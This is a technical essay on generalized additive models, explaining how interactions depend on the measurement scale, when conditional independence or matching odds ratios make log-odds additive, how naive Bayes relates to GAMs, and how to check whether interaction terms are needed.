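# Interaction effects in generalized additive models, and when an additive model is enough

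## Additive models, interactions and the scale on which they are measured

A generalized additive model (GAM) predicts an outcome by adding up one curve for each input variable, or feature. A hospital might use one to estimate a patient's risk of death from age, blood pressure and a few laboratory values. The model adds the heights of the curves at that patient's values. Since each curve depends on a single feature, anyone can plot it and compare it with what they know of the subject. But a purely additive model cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Whether that does any harm depends on the data and, less obviously, on the scale on which the model adds the curves.

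### The model and how software fits it

Linear and logistic regression multiply each feature by a coefficient and add up the products. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each product with a smooth function whose form comes from the data:

g(E[Y | x₁, …, xₚ]) = α + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[Y | x₁, …, xₚ] is the expected outcome for a case with those feature values, α is a constant, and the f's are the shape functions. The right-hand side is the model's score. The link function g transforms the expected outcome to the scale on which the terms add. For an outcome such as a temperature, g usually leaves the value unchanged. For a yes/no outcome, the expected value is a probability p, and the usual link is the log-odds, or logit, log(p/(1 − p)). The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts a score back to a probability, so a score of 0 means 50%.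 Adding 1 to f₁ and subtracting 1 from f₂ would not change any prediction, so Hastie and Tibshirani require each shape function to average zero and leave the overall level to α.

Their fitting procedure, backfitting, subtracts the current curves of all but one feature from the outcome, smooths what remains against that feature, and cycles through the features until the fit stops improving. For yes/no outcomes, an outer loop repeats this on an adjusted version of the outcome. Working one feature at a time was much of the attraction, because a smoother estimates the outcome at a point by averaging over nearby cases, and hardly any cases are nearby when many features are used at once.

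Backfitting required the analyst to decide in advance how flexible each curve should be, which many people thought too subjective for serious use. The method that has largely replaced it, described by Simpson (2025) in *Method*, represents each curve as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions. The software picks the weights that maximise the fit to the data minus a penalty for wiggliness, measured by the integral of the curve's squared second derivative. The software also sets the strength of the penalty from the data.

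However the curves were obtained, if one feature changes from a to b and the others stay fixed, every other term cancels and the score changes by f(b) − f(a), where f is that feature's curve. If the score is on the log-odds scale, this multiplies the odds by e^(f(b) − f(a)). Both changes are the same for every case, so a graph of f shows everything the model does with that feature, which makes the model open to inspection.

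In an early example of this limitation, Hastie and Tibshirani modelled five-year survival among 306 breast cancer patients from age, year of operation and number of positive lymph nodes. Straight-line terms left a deviance (a measure of misfit) of 328.75. Three smooth curves reduced it to 308.22, using the equivalent of about eight parameters. An earlier model that three other statisticians had built by hand had a still lower deviance, 302.30, with seven parameters. It included the product of age and year of operation, which a sum of separate curves cannot represent. The hand-built model also used different shapes for age and node count, so the whole difference in deviance cannot be attributed to the product.

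### A test with four points

*Function Trees*, a 2024 paper on transparent models, has a plain definition. According to *Function Trees* (2024), two features interact in a function F if the change in F from altering one of them depends on the value of the other. To turn this into a number, take two values a and a′ of the first feature and two values b and b′ of the second, hold everything else fixed, and compute

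F(a, b) − F(a, b′) − F(a′, b) + F(a′, b′)

Grouped differently, this is the effect of moving the first feature from a′ to a when the second sits at b, minus the effect of the same move when the second sits at b′. If F is a function of the first feature plus a function of the second, every piece appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the total is zero. The converse holds too. Suppose the four-point difference is zero for every choice of values. Fix a′ and b′ as reference points and rearrange:

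F(x₁, x₂) = F(x₁, b′) + F(a′, x₂) − F(a′, b′)

The right-hand side is a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂ plus a constant, so the four-point difference is zero everywhere exactly when the two features do not interact.

When there are more than two features, the same argument works at each setting of the others, so F is the sum of one function that omits the first feature and another that omits the second. *META-ANOVA* (2024) uses the general version: k features have no joint interaction if F is a sum of k or fewer functions, each leaving out one of the k. If F is smooth, the four-point difference equals the integral of its mixed second derivative over the rectangle with those four corners. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) writes out this identity for a function of two quantities.

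The function F = x₁·x₂ has the four-point difference (a − a′)(b − b′), which is never zero when both features change. For example, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 adds 3 to the product if x₂ is 3 and 10 if x₂ is 10. For positive values, log F = log x₁ + log x₂, so the four-point difference of log F is zero everywhere. Taking the logarithm loses no information, since F and log F can each be computed from the other and both put all cases in the same order. Whether two features interact can therefore be determined only once the scale is specified.

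### One pair of features on three scales

For yes/no outcomes, whether two factors interact is ambiguous because the model adds effects in log-odds, while most people think in probabilities. Suppose a patient with neither of two risk factors has log-odds of −3, and each factor adds 2, so that the model is additive in log-odds by construction.

| Scale | Neither factor | Either one | Both | Four-point difference |
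|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | +24.1 points |
| Log of probability | −3.05 | −1.31 | −0.31 | −0.74 |

Each factor alone raises the risk by about 22 percentage points. Adding both rises to the baseline would give a patient with both factors a risk of 49.0%, but the model predicts 73.1%, so the interaction is positive on the probability scale. It is negative on the relative-risk scale, because the first factor multiplies the risk by 5.7 and the second by only a further 2.7. The same predictions show no interaction on the log-odds scale.

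A model that is additive in log-odds can still have interactions in probability, because the curve that converts log-odds to probability bends. For smooth shape functions with slopes f₁′ and f₂′, the mixed second derivative of the probability is f₁′·f₂′·p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). It is zero only where one of the shape functions is flat or where p is 50%. If two factors both raise the risk, each strengthens the other's effect on the probability when p is below 50% and weakens it when p is above 50%. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) makes the same point about logistic regression, where a zero coefficient on the product term does not make the interaction in probability zero.

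*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026) calls this kind of interaction "mechanical" and reserves "conceptual" for one that is present in the score itself. The distinction is useful to a model builder because only a conceptual interaction calls for an extra term. Mechanical interactions are still real, though the name can suggest otherwise. Removing one risk factor cuts the risk by 46 points for the patient who has both, but by 22 for the patient who has only that one, and this difference matters to someone with a single treatment to give.

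Variables can also interact on the probability scale even when an additive model of the log-odds misses little. *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023) gives an example in which the joint effect of smoking and asbestos exposure on risk differs from the sum of their separate effects. Neither a logistic model nor a model that is additive in the logarithm of the risk detects an interaction in the same data.

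### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Changing the scale can remove some interactions but not others. The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) distinguished the two kinds in *On interpretation of interactions*. He imagined a memory experiment in which recall falls more steeply over time in one condition than in another. Whether forgetting is really faster in that condition depends on how the quality of the stored memory translates into the probability of a correct answer, which nobody knows. Loftus sketched four increasing functions that could relate the two. Two preserved the interaction, the third removed it and the fourth reversed it.

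Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an everyday example, which they credit to Loftus. Over a 100 km trip, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, but driving at 70 km/h instead of 60, also an increase of 10 km/h, saves only about 14. Starting speed and speed increase therefore have additive effects when the outcome is speed, but they interact when the outcome is travel time.

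In a crossover interaction, the direction of one feature's effect reverses depending on the value of another, as with a drug that helps younger patients and harms older ones. An increasing transformation cannot remove this interaction because it preserves order. In an additive model, changing a feature from a to b changes the linear predictor by f(b) − f(a), which has the same sign for every patient. A GAM with any of the usual link functions will therefore misrepresent the drug's effect unless it includes a term that depends on both treatment and age.

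Wagenmakers and colleagues add a borderline class of interactions, in which one feature has no effect at some level of the other. Strictly speaking, no transformation removes these either. In practice, the claim depends on two values being exactly equal, which is hard to establish, especially near 0% or 100%, where real differences become too small to detect.

When each feature takes only two values, the absence of a crossover guarantees that some increasing transformation makes the function additive. With more values, there may be no such transformation, because it has to remove the interaction for every pair of values of one feature combined with every pair of values of the other. For example, x₁ + x₂ + x₁²·x₂ increases in both features wherever they are positive, yet no smooth increasing transformation makes it additive.

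Researchers easily overlook all this. Wagenmakers and colleagues showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a plot with a removable interaction and a conclusion about memory that the plot didn't support, and four of them identified the problem. The same team examined the 66 significant two-by-two interactions that one journal of ageing research published in 2008 and classed four as nonremovable. These figures come from psychology, where the quantity of interest usually can't be measured directly, and they don't carry over directly to a model that predicts deaths or loan defaults. But in other fields too, many reported interactions depend as much on the scale of measurement as on the relationship being studied.

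### Choosing the scale

Rohrer and Arslan (2021) treat the choice of scale as dependent on what the result is for. In their simulated company, a mentoring programme lowers the chance that a remote employee quits from 4.5% to 1.1%, and the chance that an on-site employee quits from 46.0% to 32.1%. The effect is larger for remote staff in log-odds (a drop of 1.46 against 0.59) and as a relative reduction (76% against 30%), but much larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4). A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible this year should mentor the on-site workers. If it expects the high quitting rate on site to pass, and takes the log-odds to reflect underlying dissatisfaction, it might sensibly choose the remote workers.

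Psychologists tend to read the interaction directly from the logistic coefficient, while an editorial in a leading sociology journal told authors never to do so. Rohrer and Arslan recommend stating the assumption about scale and reporting results on every defensible scale. When probabilities stay close to 50%, the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities is nearly straight, so results on the two scales will mostly agree.

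The builder of a GAM has to choose one scale on which to add the terms, even if the results are reported on others, and this choice determines which interactions need their own terms. Log-odds are a reasonable starting point. Hastie and Tibshirani point out that a sum of curves can take any value while a probability cannot, and that a different base rate in the population changes only the constant. The true log-odds are also guaranteed to be additive if the features are conditionally independent given the label.

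The scale matters less if the model only has to rank cases. Chang (2026), in *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*, notes that any strictly increasing transformation of a score preserves the ranking. So when an interaction is removable, some additive score still ranks the cases correctly, though a model fitted on the log-odds scale may not recover that score.

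### Can people read a curve in log-odds?

The case for GAMs depends on people reading the curves correctly, and a curve in log-odds is hard to read. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people, Alice and Bob, whose risks of a bad outcome are 10% and 25% under a logistic model. Both are told that raising one feature by one unit adds 1.61 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 5. This increase takes Alice's risk to 35.7% and Bob's to 62.5%. With a cut-off at 50%, Bob becomes high-risk and Alice does not, but neither could have known this from the 1.61 without converting log-odds to probabilities.

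The team then tested AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan. Each participant saw the coefficients of small two-feature logistic models, together with an input and its output, and had to predict how the output would change when one feature changed. They did the same for a linearised version of each model, which replaces the S-shaped conversion with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. Of 101 people invited, 36 gave usable answers. Participants predicted the direction of the change correctly more often with the linearised models, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the size of the change, the difference was 23 to 50 points, and the most common response for the logistic models was "don't know". When asked which kind of model was easiest to use, participants most often answered "neither". Slightly fewer chose the linearised models, and only one chose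 the logistic ones.

This is good evidence that even professional model builders do not convert log-odds to probabilities in their heads. It is weaker evidence against GAMs, because the participants saw only coefficients and no curves. Dervovic and colleagues list curved shape functions as future work. Nobody told the participants what kind of model they were looking at, so they had to guess the conversion from three training examples. The study did not test readers who know the link function and have a probability scale printed beside the curve, and such readers are better placed to interpret the model.

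The linearised model is a possible remedy that barely affects ranking. On the team's credit and bankruptcy data, it lowered the AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of a one-layer additive model by about 0.003. It does more harm where the exact probability matters, because risks below about 7% or above 93% become 0% or 100%, as happened to roughly 80% of predictions on one lending dataset. It also leaves some interaction in probability. For the two risk factors in the table above, it gives risks of 0%, 30.8%, 30.8% and 69.2%, which reduces the four-point difference from 24.1 to 7.7 percentage points. The remaining difference comes entirely from the cut-off at zero.

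## Conditional independence given the label, and what it does and does not guarantee

A doctor can combine two test results by adding up the evidence from each. This is exactly right if the results are independent among patients with the disease and also among patients without it. This condition, called conditional independence given the label, guarantees that the true log-odds contain no interaction. The converse is false, because the true log-odds can be additive even when the two results are strongly related within both groups. Correlated features are therefore not in themselves a reason to reject a GAM.

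### From Bayes' rule to a sum of curves

Let p₁(x) be the density of the features among cases with label 1, and p₀(x) the density among cases with label 0. For yes/no features, these are simply the shares of each class that have each combination of values. By Bayes' rule, the probability of label 1 is P(Y = 1)·p₁(x)/p(x), where p(x) is the density of the features in the whole population. The probability of label 0 has the same form. Dividing one by the other cancels p(x), and taking logarithms gives

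log-odds(x) = log [P(Y = 1)/P(Y = 0)] + log [p₁(x)/p₀(x)]

The first term, the log prior odds, depends only on how common the two labels are. Everything specific to the case enters through the density ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x). Chang notes that no score for ranking cases has a higher AUC than this ratio.

Now suppose the features are conditionally independent. Each class density is then a product of one density per feature, p₁₁(x₁)·p₁₂(x₂)·… for label 1 and p₀₁(x₁)·p₀₂(x₂)·… for label 0. The logarithm turns the products into sums:

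log-odds(x) = log prior odds + log [p₁₁(x₁)/p₀₁(x₁)] + log [p₁₂(x₂)/p₀₂(x₂)] + …

This is a GAM in which each shape function is, up to a constant, the log ratio of that feature's densities in the two classes. If 80% of infected patients and 20% of uninfected patients have a fever, the shape function for fever equals log 4 ≈ 1.39 when fever is present and −1.39 when it is absent.

Naive Bayes computes this sum whether or not the features are independent, so its score is always additive. Rubinstein and Hastie (1997), in *Discriminative vs Informative Learning*, state as a theorem that naive Bayes classifiers are a special case of GAMs. The case is narrow because naive Bayes derives each curve from one feature at a time, while a GAM adjusts all its curves together to predict the label. If two features carry the same information, naive Bayes counts it twice, which a GAM avoids.

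Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, work through an extreme case of double counting. Feature B is an exact copy of feature A, feature C is independent of both, and the two labels are equally common. If A alone implies a 70% chance of label 1, and C alone a 20% chance, the correct odds are (0.7/0.3)·(0.2/0.8) = 0.58, a probability of 37%. Naive Bayes multiplies by 0.7/0.3 a second time because of B, gets a probability of 58%, and picks the wrong label. The true log-odds are still a function of A plus a function of C, so a GAM can represent them exactly, even though A and B are completely dependent.

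### The exact condition

To see what the log-odds look like in general, write each class density as the product of its single-feature densities times a dependence factor:

p₁(x) = p₁₁(x₁)·p₁₂(x₂)·…·d₁(x), and likewise p₀(x) with d₀(x)

The factor d₁(x) is the number of times more common a combination of values is in class 1 than it would be if the features were independent there. Substituting both densities into Bayes' rule gives

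log-odds(x) = naive Bayes score + log d₁(x) − log d₀(x)

The naive Bayes score is a sum of single-feature functions. So, if every combination of values can occur in both classes, the true log-odds are additive exactly when log d₁(x) − log d₀(x) is additive. Conditional independence meets this condition by making both factors equal to 1, but two weaker conditions are also enough. If the factors are equal, they cancel, and even naive Bayes gives the right log-odds. If they differ but log d₁(x) − log d₀(x) is still a sum of single-feature functions, naive Bayes gives the wrong log-odds, but a GAM can still be exactly right because its curves can include that difference.

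*Generalised logistic regression with vine copulas* (2024) builds a classifier on the same identity for continuous features. The dependence factor is then a copula density, which describes how features vary together, apart from their individual distributions. The method allows some features to depend on each other within each class, and the extra terms matter only where the two classes' log copula densities differ appreciably. Adding such a term generally changes the constant and the shape of the single-feature curves, as well as creating an interaction. A GAM can therefore capture part of what looks like dependence.

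With two features, the condition becomes easy to check. Taking the four-point difference of both sides of Bayes' rule removes the prior odds, and leaves the four-point difference of log p₁ minus that of log p₀. For yes/no features, the four-point difference of log p₁ is the logarithm of

p₁(1, 1)·p₁(0, 0) / [p₁(1, 0)·p₁(0, 1)]

which is the odds ratio between the two features within class 1, a standard measure of association that equals 1 when they are independent. Two yes/no features therefore do not interact in log-odds exactly when their odds ratio is the same in both classes. It can be 1, 12 or 1,000. An analyst can check this by making one two-by-two table for each class.

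### Three pairs of yes/no features

The table below gives three artificial populations in which the two labels are equally common. Each row lists the shares of one class that have both features, only the first, only the second, or neither.

| Population | Class | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1 |
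| | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Same dependence | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12 |
| | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Opposite dependence | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1/16 |
| | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 16 |

Because the labels are equally common, the true log-odds of a combination are the logarithm of the ratio of its share in class 1 to its share in class 0. The accuracies below assume unlimited training data and a 50% cut-off.

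| Population | True log-odds with both, one, neither | Four-point difference | Best possible accuracy | GAM | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.77, 0, −2.77 | 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Same dependence | 1.10, 0, −1.10 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Opposite dependence | −1.39, 1.39, −1.39 | −5.55 | 80% | 50% | 50% |

In the independent population, each feature is present in 80% of class 1 and 20% of class 0, as in the fever example. Naive Bayes and a GAM both recover the truth.

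In the population with the same dependence in both classes, people who have one feature usually have the other, whichever class they belong to. Having both is three times as common in class 1 as in class 0, so the true probability of label 1 for a person with both is 75%, and a GAM gives this value. Naive Bayes uses only the rate of each feature, 70% in class 1 and 30% in class 0, so it computes odds of (0.7/0.3)² = 5.44 and gives 84.5%. The log dependence factors differ by −0.60 for people with both features, 0 for people with one and +0.60 for people with neither. This difference falls by the same amount with each added feature, so the GAM can correct the double counting without a pair term by making both curves shallower.

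The population with opposite dependence is a noisy version of exclusive or (XOR), in which most people with label 1 have exactly one of the two features. Each feature occurs in half of each class, so neither predicts the label alone. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood fits a GAM's curves so that, at every value of each feature, the average predicted probability equals the true share of positive cases. Here that share is always 50%, so the best-fitting GAM has flat curves and predicts 50% for everyone. More generally, whenever each feature taken alone has the same distribution in both classes, the best-fitting GAM predicts the overall share of positive cases for everyone.

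The model that fits the probabilities best has 50% accuracy. Someone who wanted only labels could instead use an additive score that assigns label 1 to everyone with at least one feature, which is right 65% of the time. This is the highest accuracy an additive score can reach. A more accurate score would have to rank people with exactly one feature above both those with two and those with none, which an additive score cannot do.

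### Normally distributed features

When the features have a normal (Gaussian) distribution in each class, the log-odds are a quadratic function of the features. Two features interact through their product, whose coefficient is the difference between the two classes' corresponding entries in the precision matrix, the inverse of the covariance matrix. The product therefore appears in the best classification rule exactly when that entry differs between the classes. *Innovated interaction screening for high-dimensional nonlinear classification* (Fan, Kong and colleagues, 2015) uses this fact to search for interactions.

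With two features of unit variance and correlation ρ, the off-diagonal entry of the precision matrix is −ρ/(1 − ρ²). If the correlation is 0.5 in class 1 and 0 in class 0, the entries are −0.667 and 0, and the log-odds contain the term 0.667·x₁·x₂. This interaction is large, since raising x₁ from −1 to 1 adds 2.67 more to the log-odds when x₂ is 1 than when it is −1. If both classes have correlation 0.5 and the same variances, the term vanishes and the log-odds are linear in the features. This is the setting of linear discriminant analysis, which allows correlated features.

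Comparing correlations between the classes is not enough, because the precision entry also depends on the variances and on the other features. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 in both classes, but the standard deviations are 1 in class 1 and 2 in class 0. The precision entries are then −0.667 and −0.167, so the interaction has coefficient 0.5. A third feature can also create an interaction, even when the first two have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.5 in both classes. If the third feature is uncorrelated with them in class 1 but has correlation 0.5 with each in class 0, the coefficient on x₁·x₂ is 0.167.

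Fan and colleagues simulate the effect of leaving out interactions, using 200 features and 100 cases per class. The class means are identical, and only three features matter. Two linear classifiers got about 50% of cases wrong, no better than guessing. The team's method, which selects product terms, got 26% wrong, close to the 24% error of a procedure given the relevant terms in advance. A GAM might have done better than the linear classifiers, however, because it can represent the square of a single feature. Fan and colleagues count these squares as interactions, and in their example the squares have coefficients twice as large as those of the products. The simulation therefore does not separate the error from assuming additivity from the error from assuming linearity.

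### When the features are causes of the label

Conditional independence is a natural assumption for the symptoms of a disease. If the disease causes fever and rash through separate mechanisms, then fever may not help predict rash among people who have the disease. In many risk models, though, the features are possible causes of the outcome, such as smoking or high blood pressure, and the assumption fails even in the simplest cases.

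Take two independent causes, each present in half the population, and let the log-odds of disease be −2 with neither, 0 with either one and 2 with both. The model is additive by construction. The corresponding probabilities are 11.9%, 50%, 50% and 88.1%. Among people with the disease, those who lack one cause are more likely to have the other, since something probably made them ill. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) gives a formula for the dependence that this creates. Within a class c, the odds ratio between two independent causes becomes

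P(c | neither)·P(c | both) / [P(c | first only)·P(c | second only)]

For people with the disease, this is 0.119 × 0.881/0.25 = 0.42. For people without it, the two probabilities in the numerator swap places, so the result is again 0.42. A GAM is exact here even though the causes are independent in the population and dependent within both classes.

The two classes match because dividing the formula for one class by the formula for the other gives the exponential of the four-point difference in the log-odds, which is 1 when the log-odds are additive. If the causes are already associated in the population, the formula multiplies their existing odds ratio in both classes, so that odds ratio cancels in the division, just as p(x) did in Bayes' rule. Whether the log-odds are additive depends only on how the label depends on the features, and the features may have any joint distribution.

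*Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) shows that independent causes remain unassociated within one class when they do not interact in the logarithm of the probability of that class. But two independent yes/no causes that both have an effect cannot remain unassociated in both classes, so they are never conditionally independent given the label. To see why, write p₀₀, p₁₀, p₀₁ and p₁₁ for the probabilities of disease with neither cause, the first only, the second only and both. Independence among the sick requires p₀₀·p₁₁ = p₁₀·p₀₁. Independence among the healthy requires the same equation for the probabilities of staying healthy, which, given the first equation, reduces to p₀₀ + p₁₁ = p₁₀ + p₀₁. Two pairs of numbers with the same sum and the same product are the same pair, so p₀₀ must equal p₁₀ or p₀₁, and in either case one of the causes has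 no effect. A GAM does not need conditional independence given the label, so it can still be useful for such risk factors.

### Dependence that no pair reveals

Checking every pair of features within each class can miss an interaction among three. One example is noisy parity, the three-feature version of XOR. It has three independent yes/no features, each present half the time. The probability of label 1 is 90% when an odd number of them are present and 10% when the number is even.

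Within class 1, each of the four odd combinations has probability 0.225 and each of the four even ones 0.025. Fixing the values of two features leaves one odd and one even combination, so every pair of values has probability 0.225 + 0.025 = 0.25. The same is true in class 0. Each pair of features is therefore independent within each class, with an odds ratio of 1, and an analyst who checked all three pairs would find no dependence.

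If we code each feature as +1 when present and −1 when absent, the true log-odds are 2.20 times the product of all three, with no main effects or pair terms. The best classifier is right 90% of the time, but a GAM predicts 50% for everyone, even with all three pair terms added. Conditional independence given the label rules out an interaction only if it holds for all the features jointly.

Exact parity is rare in practice, but milder three-way dependence can also make naive Bayes err, even when pairwise dependence is the same in both classes. Kuncheva (2006), in *On the optimality of Naïve Bayes with dependent binary features*, generated 10,000 random populations with three yes/no features, two equally common classes, and the same covariance between each pair of features in both classes. Naive Bayes misclassified at least one of the eight feature combinations in about 57% of these populations.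 Its error rate averaged 1.6 percentage points above the best possible, compared with 5.6 points when the covariances could differ between classes.

### The right class with the wrong probability

A classifier that only assigns labels can be correct even when its probabilities are far off. In an example from Domingos and Pazzani, naive Bayes estimates a 0.99 probability that a case belongs to the positive class, when the true probability is 0.51. It still assigns the correct label because both probabilities are above 0.5.

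Zhang (2004), in *The Optimality of Naive Bayes*, makes this precise by writing the true odds as the naive Bayes odds multiplied by a factor that collects all the dependence among the features. The factor is d₁(x)/d₀(x), written as a product of one ratio per feature. It equals 1 if each feature's dependence on the others is equally strong in both classes, or if the dependences favouring one class cancel those favouring the other. Naive Bayes picks the right label unless the factor moves the odds across 1. In the population with the same dependence, the factor for people with both features is 0.55, which reduces the odds from 5.44 to 3 and leaves the label unchanged.

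Zhang also examines normally distributed features, where the cancellation can hold for every case. Two features might have the same variance, the same covariance in both classes and the same difference in mean between the classes. If the labels are equally common and the features have correlation ρ, the naive Bayes log-odds are 1 + ρ times the true log-odds in every case. Naive Bayes therefore always picks the more probable label, but at a correlation of 0.5 it turns a true probability of 73% into 82%. A second condition in the same theorem can never be met, because it requires the covariance of two features to exceed their common variance.

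For two yes/no features and equally common labels, Kuncheva proves that naive Bayes assigns the best label to every combination whenever the covariance between the features is the same in both classes. Additive log-odds instead require the odds ratio between the features to be the same in both classes. For example, suppose class 1 stays as in the population with the same dependence, but the shares in class 0 are 0.36, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.36. The covariance is 0.11 in both classes, and naive Bayes labels every combination correctly. But the odds ratios are 12 and 6.6, so the log-odds contain an interaction of 0.60, and neither naive Bayes nor a GAM can give the right probabilities.

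When the interaction is stronger, a GAM can also predict the same labels as the true model but get the probabilities wrong. Domingos and Pazzani prove that naive Bayes can learn any noise-free rule of the form "positive if all of these features are present". Suppose a noisy version has two independent features, each present half the time, and the probability of a positive label is 90% with both features and 10% otherwise. The four-point difference in log-odds is 4.39. The best-fitting GAM predicts 81% with both, 19% with one and 1.2% with neither. With a cut-off at 50%, it makes the same decisions as the true model. But a doctor who used its probabilities to reassure patients with neither feature would understate their risk by a factor of eight.

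An additive model cannot represent XOR, even if it only has to predict the labels correctly. Domingos and Pazzani show that, when every feature has a finite set of unordered values, naive Bayes can be optimal only if some linear function of yes/no indicators for those values separates the classes. A GAM on such features is also a linear function of the indicators, so it has the same limit. How to evaluate an additive classifier therefore depends on how its output will be used. If people will use the probabilities, good accuracy is little evidence of whether the model needs interactions.

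### Choosing between naive Bayes and a GAM

Naive Bayes and the GAM both produce additive scores, so the choice between them is about how to estimate the curves. Rubinstein and Hastie compared them on simulated data with two features, where the log-odds were additive but the features were dependent within each class. One class formed a ring and the other formed two mounds inside it. Both methods could represent the same curves, but with unlimited data the GAM reaches the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve, while naive Bayes has a higher error rate of 9.0%.

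With little data, the order reversed. Over 25 training sets, each with 25 cases per class, naive Bayes averaged 11.1% errors and the GAM 11.4%, with standard errors of about 0.05 percentage points. Rubinstein and Hastie point out that fitting only the label ignores the information in how the features are distributed, which naive Bayes uses. The difference is small and comes from one artificial example, but it is a reason not to treat a win for naive Bayes in a small sample as evidence that the features are independent.

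Domingos and Pazzani found something similar on 28 real datasets. Naive Bayes had an average accuracy of 79.1%, against 77.2% for C4.5, a decision-tree program that can represent interactions, and was more accurate on 19 of the datasets. Many of the datasets had strong dependence between features within each class, but average dependence explained only 4% of the variation in the accuracy gap. This supports the theory, in which dependence matters only where it differs between classes in a way that single-feature curves can't account for. It doesn't show that interactions are rare, because the datasets were mostly small, a single decision tree is a weak baseline by current standards, and the comparison measured only accuracy.

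A method between the two keeps the curves from naive Bayes but estimates a weight for each from the data. Terner, Petersen and Wang (2025), in *Discriminative classification with generative features*, estimate the log density ratio of each feature separately and then use these ratios as the inputs to a logistic regression. Naive Bayes is the special case in which every weight is 1. In the population with the same dependence, weights of 0.65 remove the double counting completely. In simulations with 32 features, the method had lower error than both naive Bayes and logistic regression on the raw features once the training set was large. The weighted score is still a sum of single-feature functions, so the improvement did not come from interaction terms.

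Terner and colleagues note that the correct weight is sometimes negative, which matters when reading the graphs. Suppose two normal features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.6 in both classes, and the means in class 1 are higher by 1 for the first feature and by 0.3 for the second. The naive Bayes curve for the second feature slopes upwards, because high values are more common in class 1. The correct additive curve slopes downwards, at −0.47 per unit, because the second feature's mean is only 0.3 higher in class 1, while the correlation with the first feature would predict 0.6. Both curves are valid, since the naive Bayes curve describes the second feature by itself and the additive curve describes its contribution when the first feature is held fixed.

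### Regression, where there is no label

A numeric outcome, such as a house price, has no classes within which the features could be independent. An additive model is correct if the expected outcome is a sum of single-feature functions. Otherwise, dependence among the features determines how much of the interaction the model's curves can approximate.

The cleanest example is y = x₁·x₂, where both features have a standard normal distribution and correlation r. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, derive the best additive fit from a general property: an additive fit has the smallest squared error exactly when what it leaves over averages zero at every value of each feature. Try the fit a·(x₁² + x₂²) + c. At a given x₁, the average of x₂ is r·x₁ and the average of x₂² is 1 − r² + r²·x₁². The average of what is left over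 is therefore

r·x₁² − a·x₁² − a·(1 − r² + r²·x₁²) − c

This is zero for every x₁ if a = r/(1 + r²) and c = −a·(1 − r²), and by symmetry the same values work for x₂. The variance of y is 1 + r², and the part left over has variance (1 − r²)²/(1 + r²). The share of the variance that the additive model explains is therefore

R² = 4r²/(1 + r²)²

The formula describes a model tested on the same population it was fitted to. The last column below gives the R² of the same fitted curves in a new population where the features are still standard normal but no longer correlated.

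| Correlation r | Coefficient on each square | R² in the same population | R² with the correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | −0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 | −1.80 |

When the features are uncorrelated, an additive model cannot fit any of the product x₁·x₂. At a correlation of 0.9, the two features are nearly equal, so their product is close to the square of either one, and the sum of two U-shaped curves fits it almost perfectly. An analyst who saw an R² of 0.99 would have no reason to look for an interaction.

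The curves nevertheless describe poorly how y depends on x₁ and x₂. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, the outcome is −1 but the model predicts 0.90. Such cases are rare while the correlation lasts. If it disappears, perhaps because the model is used in another hospital or region, they become common, and the model does much worse than always guessing the average (a negative R²). A model with the product term would still work without changes. High accuracy is therefore enough to justify an additive model for predictions within the same population, but not for questions about what would happen if one feature changed while the other stayed the same.

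The zero in the first row also depends on the features being centred on zero. If two independent features have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, their product is 9 plus 3 times each feature's deviation from its mean, plus the product of the two deviations. An additive model can capture everything except the last term, so it explains 18/19, or about 95%, of the variance. This is why products of quantities that are always positive and vary modestly around their means often look nearly additive.

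An analyst also cannot detect the interaction by measuring how well each feature predicts the outcome on its own. König and colleagues compare a case where y = x₁ + x₂ and the features are independent with one where y = x₁ + x₂ + √6x₁x₂ and the features have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains exactly half of the variance in y, and the two together explain all of it. An additive model explains all of the variance in the first case but misses 26% of it in the second.

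## Finding which features interact

Thirty features form 435 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. Nobody could inspect a model that included every pair, so the builder of a GAM has to find out whether interactions matter and then which pairs to add. The builder can largely answer the first question by fitting one extra model. Choosing the pairs is harder, because correlated features and chance can make the wrong pairs look useful.

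### Comparing a GAM with an unrestricted model

The easiest check is to fit a GAM and a model that allows any interaction, and compare their errors on held-out cases. Ideally, the two models differ in nothing else. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, fitted the same tree-based method twice to 5,000 simulated cases with 100 features, eight of which affected the outcome. Trees with a single split add up to a GAM, because each tree uses only one feature, while larger trees allow interactions. The GAM's average absolute error was 0.61 times the error from always guessing the median, and the unrestricted model's was 0.49 times.

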